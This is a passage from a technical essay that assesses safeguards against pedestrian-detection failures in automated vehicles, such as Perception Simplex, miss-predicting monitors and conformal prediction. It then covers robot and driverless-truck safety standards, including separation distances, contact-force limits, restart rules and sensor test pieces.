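Uber also simulated the Tempe crash with a version of the software from September 2018. This version classified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than four seconds before that impact, and the simulated car did not hit her.

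Uber ran this test itself, on a crash whose details it already knew, and it made several changes at once. Some of them can't have contributed. With about 80 metres left, the car could stop by braking gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, so the simulation never reached an emergency in which ending the pause would matter. Because the new software also labelled the woman correctly, the result doesn't show whether keeping her tracking history would have been enough if the label had kept switching. That is the more useful question, since no classifier is always right.

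The speeds and distances in the crash log allow a rough estimate of what the emergency changes alone could have done. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's old limits, it would have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39. If the braking had built up at the new, faster rate to the same maximum force, the car would still have hit her, but at about 24 mph, which might have saved her life.

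Uber shortened the pause in stages before removing it, and told the NTSB that needless hard braking had not increased. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. A car at that speed needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so the software can gather evidence for longer before it has to act. Uber's result is therefore reassuring for slow city driving, but it is little evidence of what would happen at the Tempe car's speed.

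Keeping the tracking history addresses wrong labels (type 2) and the wrong paths that follow from them (type 3), but only while the software is still tracking the person. In San Francisco, Cruise's software lost track of the pedestrian, so it would also have needed a rule that a pedestrian who vanishes from the object list is probably still nearby.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car could also avoid depending on labels in the first place. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, argue that avoiding a collision doesn't require classification. Let *x* be the car's position and *O*₁ to *O*ₘ the regions that obstacles occupy. The car is safe if it stays outside every region, which is the same as staying outside all of them combined:

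*x* ∉ *O*₁ and … and *x* ∉ *O*ₘ is equivalent to *x* ∉ (*O*₁ ∪ … ∪ *O*ₘ)

The planner therefore needs a map of occupied space, but the map does not have to separate one object from another or identify them.

Avoiding obstacles without classifying them is a sound approach, but it is most useful when they stand still. When obstacles move, the car has to predict where they will be when it arrives, and Bansal and colleagues accept that classification improves this prediction. Without labels, a car can allow for each object moving anywhere it could physically reach before the car can stop. But a car that did this for everyone on the pavement of a busy street would hardly move.

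The researchers chose an existing lidar algorithm, Depth Clustering, to detect the occupied space. The stacked lasers in a spinning lidar produce vertical columns of measurements. The algorithm works up each column from the bottom, calculating the slope between neighbouring points. The slope is close to 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one point to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

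This simplicity makes a proof possible. When two beams hit an upright obstacle, the slope has to go from 0° to 90° in two steps, so at least one step must be 45° or more, far above the 10° threshold. Under the model's assumptions, the algorithm therefore can't mistake such an obstacle for road, whatever the obstacle is.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calculates how tall an obstacle must be for the sensor behind Waymo's public driving data to detect it. Within the sensor's 75-metre range, the minimum height was always under half a metre for objects at least about 20 centimetres wide. Any standing child is taller than that, but someone lying in the road may be too low to detect, at least until the car gets closer. The proof also requires one beam to hit the road in front of the obstacle, so it doesn't cover the nearest 6.7 metres around the sensor. Cruise's lidar had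 a similar blind spot in San Francisco. Extra sensors mounted low on the car can cover this space.

The researchers then ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. Outside the nearest zone, the scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. Automatic scoring counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected these too. They attributed 153 of the apparent misses to hand-drawn outlines that were too large or in the wrong place, and the other ten to the algorithm splitting one vehicle in two.

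That left no misses, which is impressive, but the people who reclassified the apparent misses were the ones whose theory predicted none. The count also combines pedestrians with vehicles and includes the same object again in successive frames. Even if all 7,565 cases were independent, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of about one in 2,500. The test measured only misses, not how often the algorithm would brake for steam, spray or a drifting plastic bag.

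Occupancy networks are a learned version of the same idea. A neural network divides the space around the car into small blocks and estimates from sensor data, often camera images alone, whether each block contains something solid. It can fill in partly hidden shapes and doesn't need lidar. But engineers can't calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the network to always detect it, and the network may miss a shape unlike anything in its training data.

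The only field evidence comes from San Francisco, where the Cruise car braked late for occupied space. By Koopman's timeline, the software predicted the collision 0.41 seconds before contact and commanded the brakes 0.16 seconds later. Nothing had triggered an earlier check for hazards.

### A second system that can brake

A car can have a separate layer that can brake when the main software fails. Running the same software on several computers would not protect against a design error, because every copy would contain it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) traces the separate layer to the Simplex architecture in control engineering, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verifiable one and switches to the simple one when the system approaches an unsafe state.

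The benefit of a backup system depends on it failing in different situations from the main software. Suppose the main software misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the backup misses one in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters. If the backup also misses half the people the main software misses, perhaps because both rely on cameras and the people are wearing dark clothes, both miss the same person once in 2,000 encounters.

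Volvo's factory emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in Tempe, comes closest to being a backup system with a record on public roads. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, it usually avoided the woman. This result calls for some caution because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and, according to the NTSB's description, the woman walked in a straight line at constant speed in all 20 variations. The simulated system also registered her as a hazard 50 metres away, as soon as she was fully within view of the camera and radar. Volvo designed the pedestrian function for speeds of up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at about that speed or slightly faster when the simulated braking began.

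The Volvo system also has to classify a pedestrian before it brakes for one, so it isn't label-independent. The reflective clothing experiment showed that such systems can miss someone completely. Still, they have the best real-world evidence of any safeguard here, which is the IIHS's comparison of crash rates. The cars in that comparison had human drivers, who are probably less likely than a second camera to fail at the same time as the first.

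Uber later fixed the problems that had led it to switch the system off. It moved its own radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system's braking command would take priority.

### Perception Simplex

Bansal and colleagues designed Perception Simplex to provide a backup with a proof. The main software, which in their tests was Baidu's Apollo, drives the car. A safety layer runs alongside it and does the following:

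1. It uses Depth Clustering to list the obstacles around the car.
2. It checks whether the main software's own object list covers each of them.
3. For any obstacle that the list leaves out, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could meet before the car can stop.
4. If they could, it applies the brakes.

The researchers prove that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle that the main software missed, as long as the obstacle is tall enough and the car stays below a certain speed:

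*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

Here *a* is the strongest safe braking, *L* is the longest processing delay and *D* is the distance at which the safety layer is certain to detect the obstacle, minus a safety margin. In the simulator, with braking of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.71 metres per second, or about 40 mph. These figures imply that *D* was about 21 metres for an obstacle 75 centimetres tall, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. The gaps between lidar beams widen with distance, so a low object can fit between two beams.

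A delay of 0.01 seconds is optimistic, since the researchers' own worst-case measurements were 0.038 seconds for detecting obstacles and 0.010 seconds for the checks that follow. Using those measurements hardly changes the limit, but using the 0.4 seconds that Feifel and colleagues allow for processing lowers it to about 34 mph.

They tested the design in 2,400 simulated runs. The car started 10 to 100 metres from a vehicle in its path, at speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second. In a third of the runs, the researchers deleted that vehicle from the main software's output. Below the speed limit, a car with the safety layer had the same outcomes as one that braked from the first instant. Above the limit, it had more collisions than the car that braked immediately. Only three of the eight starting speeds were below the limit, and the obstacle was always a car.

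The proof leaves out much of what makes pedestrians difficult. It doesn't cover obstacles that move towards the car's path, and it assumes that every laser beam that hits something solid returns a signal, which is not true in fog, smoke or heavy rain. Someone also has to set the minimum height of obstacle that the car must avoid.

Perception Simplex probably would not have prevented the Tempe crash, although Bansal and colleagues include it among the fatal crashes that motivated their design. The safety layer checks whether the main software has registered an obstacle in the right place, but ignores the obstacle's label and predicted path. Uber's software had registered the woman for more than five seconds, so under the published rules the safety layer would not have braked.

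This restraint is deliberate. In the researchers' example, a deer jumps in front of the car. The safety layer brakes if the main software has not detected the deer and releases the brakes once it has, even if the car then hits the deer. Hitting the deer may be better than colliding with other traffic, and the safety layer can't determine which is worse. A layer that also checked the predicted path against the object's measured movement might have caught the error in Tempe, but it would also overrule the main software more often when the main software was right.

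Perception Simplex therefore protects people whom the main software never registered (type 1), but not people whose path that software predicted wrongly (type 3). It is unclear how much needless braking it causes. In one simulated drive past an obstacle in the next lane, starting at walking pace, the car braked a little more with the safety layer than with the main software alone, and lost little speed.

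Bansal and colleagues listed the safety layer's inability to do anything but brake as one of the design's main limitations. In *Synergistic Simplex*, the 2026 successor, the safety layer and the learned perception software cooperate more closely. That could reduce needless interventions, but the more the two layers share, the harder it may be to rule out an error that affects both.

### Monitors that predict a miss

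A monitor can estimate whether the detector is likely to have missed someone, so that the car can slow down without locating the person.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares two vectors representing the same image. One comes from inside YOLOv8, a common object detector, and the other from DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabelled pictures. The researchers trained the monitor on about 64,000 photographs of people so that the vectors would point in the same direction when the detector had found everyone and diverge when it had missed someone. The monitor issues a warning when the angle between them is wide.

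They set the monitor to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The table shows the share of people the detector found across all the test images and across only those the monitor accepted.

| Test images | All images | Accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds of image | 29.1% | 34.2% |

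On ordinary photographs, the monitor more than halved the share of people missed. In bad weather, when a warning matters most, the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in images the monitor had passed as safe. The six unfamiliar kinds of image include cartoons and tattoos as well as bad weather, so the low average is a better measure of how the method handles unfamiliar images than of how it would perform on roads.

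The percentage rises because the monitor discards difficult images, not because it finds more people. A car can't skip difficult scenes on the road. A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for video. At ten images a second, it would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average if the errors occurred at random. A car could wait for several warnings in a row before responding, but it would then respond later to real misses. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that running two large networks takes time, but they haven't yet studied how much.

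Other monitors have done worse. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, compared five monitors on street photographs, giving them only basic information such as the weather, the time of day and the image's brightness. They counted a miss as hazardous if the detector overlooked a stopped car directly ahead. The percentages below are calculated from their results.

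| Monitor | Hazardous misses flagged | Images flagged needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| The researchers' fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

The neural network's 85% is barely better than chance, because a monitor that flags images at random will catch about the same share of misses as the share of images it flags. The researchers present their own monitor's low rate of needless flags as an advantage, but it caught no hazardous misses. There were only about ten to catch, because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector did badly. The rules they used to exclude those conditions may be more useful than the monitor. They classed some dim city streets at night as unsafe for that detector, in terms a person can read, and a manufacturer could use this to decide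 where a car should not drive itself.

### Sets of labels with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single label with a set of possible ones, such as "pedestrian or bicycle", and guarantees how often the set will include the correct label. Suppose engineers collect 999 labelled examples of people and rank them by the score the classifier gave each for "pedestrian". They take the tenth-lowest score, say 0.03, as the cutoff. The method then includes "pedestrian" in the set for any new object that scores at least 0.03.

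The next person the car meets is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so there is a 1% chance of ranking in the bottom ten, below the cutoff. This holds for any classifier, even one with badly calibrated scores. A car could then apply a conservative default to every object whose set of possible labels includes "pedestrian", and its designers would know in advance how often the default would fail to cover a person.

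The guarantee holds only if the new person comes from the same population as the examples, so it doesn't apply in fog if the engineers collected the examples on clear days. It is also an average, so the 1% of people left out could include most wheelchair users, unless the engineers calibrate on them separately. The method doesn't limit false alarms either. At a cutoff of 0.03, "pedestrian" might remain in the set for half the bins and bollards on a street. The method can't label an object that the system hasn't detected, so it addresses only wrong labels (type 2).

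### Checking labels against the behaviour of other traffic

Drivers often notice an obstacle because the cars ahead swerve round it. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote this inference as explicit rules in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*. If several vehicles change lane near the same place, and not because of a junction, the software infers that the detector has missed an obstacle.

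In the CARLA driving simulator, the detector alone found between 23% and 93% of stopped vehicles blocking the road, depending on the recording. With the rules added, it found all of them, but the researchers had chosen recordings in which other cars always swerved. In a harder test with animals absent from the training data, the detector alone found none. With the rules, which ran only when the software was unusually uncertain, it found 29% in one simulated town and 33% in another, without false alarms.

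Finding a third of the obstacles that a detector always misses is worthwhile if the method has so few drawbacks. But none of the obstacles was a person, and the method relies on seeing other cars swerve. It could not help on an empty road at night, or if a pedestrian stepped out in front of the first car, because no car would have swerved yet.

### Driving no faster than the car can see

Every safeguard so far works better at low speed. Perception Simplex gives an equation for the highest speed at which a car can stop within the distance its sensors show to be clear. This table uses a processing delay of 0.4 seconds and assumes braking of 7.5 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one.

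| Clear distance (m) | Top speed, dry (mph) | Top speed, wet (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 11 |
| 10 | 21 | 17 |
| 20 | 33 | 25 |
| 40 | 48 | 37 |
| 80 | 71 | 53 |

The clear distance depends on where people could be hidden from view as well as on the sensors' range. If a child could step out from between parked cars five metres ahead, a car would have to drive at 14 mph or less to be sure of stopping in time. The Waymo taxi in Santa Monica was travelling at 17 mph. Driving a mile at 14 mph instead of 25 mph takes nearly two minutes longer, so a company would probably not accept this limit beside every row of parked cars. The limit is easier to defend outside a school at the start of the day, though even at 14 mph a car couldn't stop in time for someone who steps out two metres ahead.

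Bad weather shortens a lidar's range. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog, which would leave a 75-metre sensor with less than a metre in dense fog. This is probably much too pessimistic, because the rule treats scattering in the air as the only limit on range, whereas in clear air the main limit is how little light comes back from a distant surface. But even a drop in range from 40 metres to 20 lowers the top speed from which a vehicle can stop within that range on a dry road from 48 to 33 mph.

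For a car to slow down in time, its software must detect that the sensors' view has deteriorated. NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla concerns this step. A car that overestimates how far its sensors can detect objects will drive too fast. A fixed speed limit works even when the software detects no problem, so Uber added a safeguard when it cut its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25.

Lower speed mainly addresses late responses (type 4). It also makes the other failures less deadly, because a car that hits someone without braking does less harm at 20 mph than at 40.

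### Staying put after contact

After the San Francisco dragging, Cruise updated its software so that its cars would remain stationary after a similar crash. The company installed the update first in test cars with human safety drivers and said that driverless cars would get it before they returned to service (Krisher, 2023, *GM’s Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*).

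Testing such a remedy on the road is close to impossible. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without a recurrence to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 10 million miles, and about 300 million miles to show that it had fallen below one in 100 million.

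If a car must stay put only after crashes like the one in San Francisco, its software still has to recognise the type of crash, and there it misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. Requiring the car to stay put after any contact removes that step. Koopman's condition, that the car must locate everyone nearby before moving, is stricter still.

The crash suggests that a short wait would have been enough. Remote staff received delayed video showing the pedestrian on the car's bonnet, so if the car had waited ten seconds for their decision, they would have had a reason to keep it stopped. The company would still have needed to give them the authority and training to do so.

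The same rule would suit some of the machines in the workplace accidents. The laser-guided forklift in Washington State and the palletising robot at Ottogi's factory both started moving while a worker was within reach, without any confirmation that the space was empty. After any stop that brings a person close, a machine could stay still until the space is confirmed clear, either by a sensor that covers all of it or by a person who has looked.

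This safeguard would fail if the contact were too light for the machine to detect, because the machine wouldn't wait. Waiting can also do harm if a stopped car is at risk of a second collision, or if the machine's weight is resting on someone. Someone then has to come to the rescue, and needs a way to move the machine.

### Road records, simulations and proofs

The table groups the evidence for each safeguard by kind. A dash means none of the work described here provides that kind of evidence.

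| Safeguard | Failures it addresses | Road or track | Simulation or recorded data | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping tracking history | Wrong label (2), wrong path (3) | – | Uber's software avoided the Tempe crash, with other changes | – |
| Braking without a pause | Late response (4) | No rise in false hard braking at up to 25 mph | – | – |
| Label-independent detection | Never sensed (1), wrong label (2) | Cruise's car braked, but too late | No misses among 7,565 obstacles, after review by hand | Minimum detectable height in clear air |
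| Factory emergency braking | Main software's failures of types 1 to 4, if the backup detects the person | 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, with human drivers | Volvo's system avoided the Tempe crash in 17 of 20 variations | – |
| Perception Simplex | Never sensed (1) | – | Matched ideal braking below about 40 mph | No collision with stationary obstacles below a set speed |
| Predicting misses | Never sensed (1), wrong label (2) | – | People found in accepted images rose from 64% to 85% | – |
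| Conformal prediction | Wrong label (2) | – | – | Average error rate in familiar conditions |
| Checking other traffic | Never sensed (1), wrong label (2) | – | Found about a third of unfamiliar animals | – |
| Speed limited to the clear distance | Late response (4) | – | – | Stopping distance, if the car judges its view correctly |
| Staying put after contact | Losing track of a person (3) | One crash shows the need, not the effect | – | – |

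Factory emergency braking has the best road record of these safeguards, although its safety has not been proved. There is almost no road data on the safeguards that do have safety proofs. Those proofs are not stronger evidence for pedestrians than the braking record, because they hold only when their assumptions are met, and a person walking into the road in the rain violates several of those assumptions.

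Some safeguards could cover gaps in others. Perception Simplex would probably have ignored the woman in Tempe because the main software had already listed her, but software that kept her tracking history could have predicted her path. Tracking history would not help with someone the main software never listed, which is the error Perception Simplex is meant to catch. None of the tests described here combined the two, so the combined system's rate of needless braking is unknown.

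A company could test how often a safety layer would brake needlessly, without putting anyone at greater risk, by running the layer on its existing cars with the connection to the brakes switched off. It would record every moment at which the layer would have intervened and have people review the recordings. A few million miles of this would give a usable estimate of needless braking on real streets. The review would also find cases where the main software missed a pedestrian but no crash followed, which crash reports leave out.

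## What robot and vehicle safety standards require

Many factory machines have presence sensing because their standards call for it. These machines treat anything that enters a set zone as a person, and slow down or stop. This is the broadest form of conservative default, and it works in factories because designers can keep most other objects out of the zone.

A car on a street can't keep such a zone clear. At 30 mph on a dry road, a car that takes 0.4 seconds to process what it senses and then brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs about 2.2 seconds to stop. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that factory standards assume, covers 3.5 metres in that time. A car that treated every object as a person who might walk into its path would need 3.5 metres of empty space on each side. On most streets, lamp posts, parked cars and oncoming traffic are much closer than that, so the car depends on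 labels to predict which of them might move into its way. Road standards therefore require manufacturers to look for perception errors and justify the remaining risk, whereas factory standards mostly avoid the need to classify objects.

### What compliance can prove

A safety standard records what a committee agreed was good engineering practice. Manufacturers, safety authorities, employers, trade unions and consumers were among those who had a chance to take part in developing ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, according to its Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Industrial trucks* (2024). Committee members often know of unpublished accidents and near misses. But standards bodies seldom publish injury rates from before and after a rule took effect, so a standard is closer to expert opinion than to a measurement of how well its rules prevent injuries.

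Compliance still has practical value. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, which gives a robot maker's view of the 2025 changes to the robot standard, argues that clear requirements create a baseline for comparing products. In the European Union, if a machine meets a standard on an official list, authorities also assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). ISO 3691-4 joined that list in May 2024, according to Sirris, a Belgian technology centre.

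The factory accidents described earlier offer some indirect support for the rules. Several of the people who died were inside a fence that had a gap, or near a machine that nobody had locked off. But accident reports leave out factories that had the same faults and no accident, so these cases can't show how much the rules reduce the risk.

### Keeping a distance from a moving arm

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the workplace that an installer builds around it. The detailed rules for robots that share a space with workers used to be in a separate 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes those rules, according to a list of changes from ANSI, the American standards body.

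An installer can either prevent the robot from touching anyone or keep the force and pressure of any collision below set limits, as *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) summarises the choice. Preventing contact without a fence usually requires speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track the gap between person and robot. The robot must slow or stop before the gap becomes smaller than

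*S* = *S*_h + *S*_r + *S*_s + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r

where *S*_h is how far the person walks until the robot has stopped, *S*_r is how far the robot travels while the system reacts, and *S*_s is how far it travels while braking. *C* is the intrusion distance, which COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) describes as how far part of a body can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. *Z*_d and *Z*_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

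The table shows three invented cases. All three use the same braking rate for the robot and assume that the person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The intrusion distance is 0.85 metres, a common allowance for an outstretched arm. The sensor error is 40 millimetres, which The Robot Report's *Ensuring the Safe Detection of Persons w/ 2D LiDAR* (2019) gives for a safety lidar.

| Part of the distance (m) | Robot at 1.5 m/s, reacting in 0.1 s | Robot at 0.3 m/s, reacting in 0.1 s | Robot at 1.5 m/s, reacting in 0.4 s |
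|---|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 0.80 | 0.29 | 1.28 |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Intrusion | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Error in the person's position | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Error in the robot's position | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | 2.15 | 1.23 | 3.08 |

Slowing the robot to a fifth of its speed reduces the distance by less than half, because the allowance for an arm stays the same. A sensor fine enough to detect a fingertip would remove most of that allowance. The last column shows that if a camera system needed an extra 0.3 seconds to recognise a person, the robot would have to start stopping while the person was almost a metre farther away. A scanner that only detects whether a space is occupied can respond faster, so it needs less floor space and also avoids classification errors.

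Installers can work out these distances before building anything. Fraunhofer's *User Manual SSMPlugin* (2021), for example, describes an add-on to factory simulation software that helps them plan robot workplaces of this kind.

The formula protects only people the sensors can detect. It also relies on the assumed walking speed, so someone who runs or trips towards the arm could reach it before it stops.

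### When the robot may touch someone

Limiting the force of a collision protects people even if no sensor detects them. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes quasistatic contact, in which the robot clamps part of the body against something else, from transient contact, in which the person can recoil. (Certifico, an Italian publisher of compliance documents, reproduces these definitions.) For most of the body, the limits for transient contact are twice those for quasistatic contact. ISO/TS 15066 gives no transient limit for the face and skull, and installers must design the workplace to prevent such blows.

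| Part of the body | Clamping force (N) | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Brief impact force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 | No limit given |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110 to 130 | No limit given |
| Chest | 140 | 120 to 170 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 220 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190 to 300 | 280 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220 to 250 | 440 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 210 to 220 | 260 |

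A force of 140 newtons is about the weight of 14 kilograms. The pressure limit matters most for sharp or narrow tools. A robot that pushes a 0.1-square-centimetre screwdriver tip with only 50 newtons of force produces a pressure of 500 newtons per square centimetre, well above every limit in the table.

A robot's speed determines how hard it hits. ISO/TS 15066 treats the body as a spring with stiffness *k*. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring has absorbed the collision's energy, so *F*²/(2*k*) = *μv*²/2, and the highest permissible speed is

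*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

The combined mass *μ* equals 1/(1/*m*_H + 1/*m*_R), where *m*_H is the mass of the body part and *m*_R is the robot's load plus half the mass of its moving parts. Suppose the moving parts weigh 20 kilograms and the load 2, so *m*_R is 12. For the chest, the document gives a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, so the robot's speed limit is about 0.58 metres per second. A hand is stiffer but much lighter and moves out of the way more easily, so its limit is about 1.35 metres per second. If the same robot carried a 10-kilogram box instead, its limit for the chest would fall to just under 0.5 metres per second. Palletising robots often must move heavier loads faster than that, which is one reason factories put them behind fences.

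These limits rest on more published research than most rules in robot standards. Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction* explains that they are meant to prevent pain or discomfort, a stricter aim than preventing injury. Researchers at the University of Mainz found the pressures by pressing a probe against points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. This is good evidence about adults in a laboratory but weaker evidence about children or frail people, and it does not show how many injuries the limits have prevented.

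### Restarting after a stop

The EU's current machinery law, Directive 2006/42/EC, generally allows a machine to start or restart only when someone deliberately operates a control. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. ISO 3691-4 has a clause titled "Avoidance of automatic restart", which its annex links to this part of the directive.

Under ISO 13849-1, a general standard for safety controls, pressing the reset button should only make the machine ready to start, and a separate command should start it. The button should be outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it can check that nobody is inside. If they can't see the whole zone, the installer has to provide another procedure, such as a second button deep inside the zone that someone must press on the way out.

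In the 2026 death at Ottogi's factory, a colleague reportedly pressed reset and the robot started. If that account is complete, the robot lacked the separate start command. But requiring a second button might not have saved the man, because his colleague believed the cell was empty and could have pressed both. A button inside the cell might have saved him, since whoever went in to press it would probably have seen him.

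Restart rules are looser for collaborative robots. ISO/TS 15066 lets a robot that has stopped for a person resume by itself once the person has left the shared space. This is safe only if the sensors cover all of that space. The laser-guided vehicle that killed a warehouse worker in Washington State had restarted automatically without full sensor coverage.

### Testing the sensors

Protective sensors have to meet standards of their own. IEC 61496 covers light curtains, laser scanners and similar devices. Instead of asking whether a sensor can recognise a person, it asks whether the sensor can detect simple shapes that stand in for one. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, describe the test pieces for scanners as cylinders or cones that represent a whole body, a lower limb or a smaller part. Testers cover them in three materials:

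- a black one that reflects 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers
- a white one that reflects 80 to 90%
- a retroreflective one that sends light straight back to the sensor

Lidar has difficulty detecting black clothing because the fabric reflects little light back to the sensor. When an object fills the beam, the returning light is proportional to the object's reflectance divided by the square of its distance. If the amount of light were the only limit, a sensor could detect the white test piece about seven times as far away as the black one, so its safe range depends on the black test piece.

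Using retroreflective material also makes sense, given how badly two cars in the IIHS experiment responded to reflective strips. The dummies in the institute's rating tests and in the tests under the US braking rule, FMVSS 127, don't wear such strips. But a fully covered cylinder is easier to detect than strips separated by dark cloth, so passing the scanner test doesn't prove that a system would recognise a road worker.

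Standards also limit how often safety equipment may fail. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels from "a" to "e", and robots commonly need level "d", which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Memmesheimer and colleagues explain that the required level depends on how badly someone could be hurt, how long people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a German testing company, points out that other safety functions in driverless trucks depend on the system that detects people.

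Such a rate would be hard to reach with a camera classifier. If a robot meets ten people an hour and its classifier completely misses one in 10,000, it misses someone every 1,000 hours, which is 1,000 times as often as level "d" allows for a dangerous failure. The comparison is imperfect, because performance levels cover failures of the equipment and its control software, not every limit on what a working sensor can detect. But it helps explain why designers usually rely on a scanner to trigger a stop, even on a robot that also has cameras.

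IEC TS 62998 covers safety sensors more broadly, including systems that combine several of them. Its companion volume, iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, includes worked examples for a mobile robot and an outdoor site, and shows how to combine three sensors into one system. Simpler ratings don't cover every outdoor condition. For example, the safety lidar in The Robot Report's slides has a stated rain limit of 6 millimetres a minute but no limit for snow, fog or icing, which the installer has to check in field tests.

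### Cylinders that stand in for people

Tests for driverless trucks use even simpler stand-ins for people. An older European standard, EN 1525, and the American standard B56.5 specify the same two sizes of cylinder, according to NIST. EN 1525 also limits the force a truck's bumper may apply to each cylinder.

| Test piece | Diameter (mm) | Length (mm) | Maximum force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying across the path | 200 | 600 | 750 |
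| Standing upright | 70 | 400 | 250 |

ISO 3691-4 replaced EN 1525 in 2020 (BSI, *Industrial trucks*, 2020). It still uses one test cylinder to represent a person lying down and another to represent a person standing, apparently in the same sizes as before. According to Memmesheimer and colleagues, the cylinders must be dark, reflecting only 2 to 6% of light.

The upright cylinder is about as thick as a slim lower leg, and the lying one is about as thick as a torso. Neither closely resembles someone kneeling, sitting in a wheelchair, standing on a ladder or bending under a raised load. Many trucks scan a single horizontal plane near the floor. If that plane is 18 centimetres above the floor, the beam just hits the top of the lying cylinder but passes over the arm or calf of a person lying down. It also passes beneath someone leaning into the truck's path from a platform.

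EN 1525's force limits were also much less protective than those for robot arms. ISO/TS 15066 would allow a robot to clamp someone's chest with 140 newtons, less than a fifth of the 750 newtons that EN 1525 permitted against the lying test cylinder. The two documents come from different committees and periods, and bumpers and arms touch people in different ways. But a difference this large suggests that the limits were negotiated rather than based on measurements of where contact becomes unsafe.

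Standards committees know that the cylinders are crude stand-ins for people. Bostelman, Hong and Eastman report in *Safety and Performance Standard Developments for Automated Guided Vehicles* that the B56.5 committee considered adding a human-shaped test piece to the three it already had. A more realistic shape would better test cameras that look for a human outline. For laser scanners, placing the existing cylinders at more heights and angles would matter more.

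The standards also have a gap in how they deal with movement. According to ASTM's *Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017), safe control of these vehicles typically relies on sensors that detect stationary test pieces. The American standard has also made an exception for people who step into the path when the truck is already too close to stop. The exception is reasonable because no truck can stop instantly, but a compliant truck can still hit someone at a blind corner (type 4) unless the site makes it slow down there.

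### Robots among the public and humanoids

The factory rules do not cover shops and parks. ISO 3691-4 excludes trucks intended for public zones or driving on public roads, and ISO 10218-2 excludes places open to the public or to non-working adults, according to ISO (2025). Memmesheimer and colleagues note that industrial standards assume healthy, working adults who have learned about the risks. A child running at 2.8 metres per second would add 0.6 metres to the first separation distance in the earlier table, and might not know the robot was dangerous.

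Presence sensing also does not prevent harm that the robot causes indirectly. Memmesheimer and colleagues give the example of a litter-collecting robot that picks up someone's medical supplies, or knocks over a charcoal grill and scatters embers. To avoid these accidents, the robot must recognise objects as well as keep away from people.

Their own trials suggest that caution has few drawbacks when a robot is slow. A litter-collecting robot in a Munich park moved at about 0.3 metres per second and steered clear of people. In one run it missed seven of the 23 pieces of litter that the testers had put down, mostly because it bypassed litter near people. A sweeping robot in a railway underpass in Ulm had less room. When it turned at the end of its path, it left a passage only about 60 centimetres wide between itself and the wall. If it had to keep two metres from everyone, it could hardly work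 there while people were passing.

ISO 13482 is the closest thing to a general safety standard for robots in public places. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as household helpers and machines that carry people. Its replacement will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, including the conditions for physical contact with people. The new edition had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. Commercial floor-cleaning robots have their own standard, IEC 63327, which mentions that they will work around crowds.

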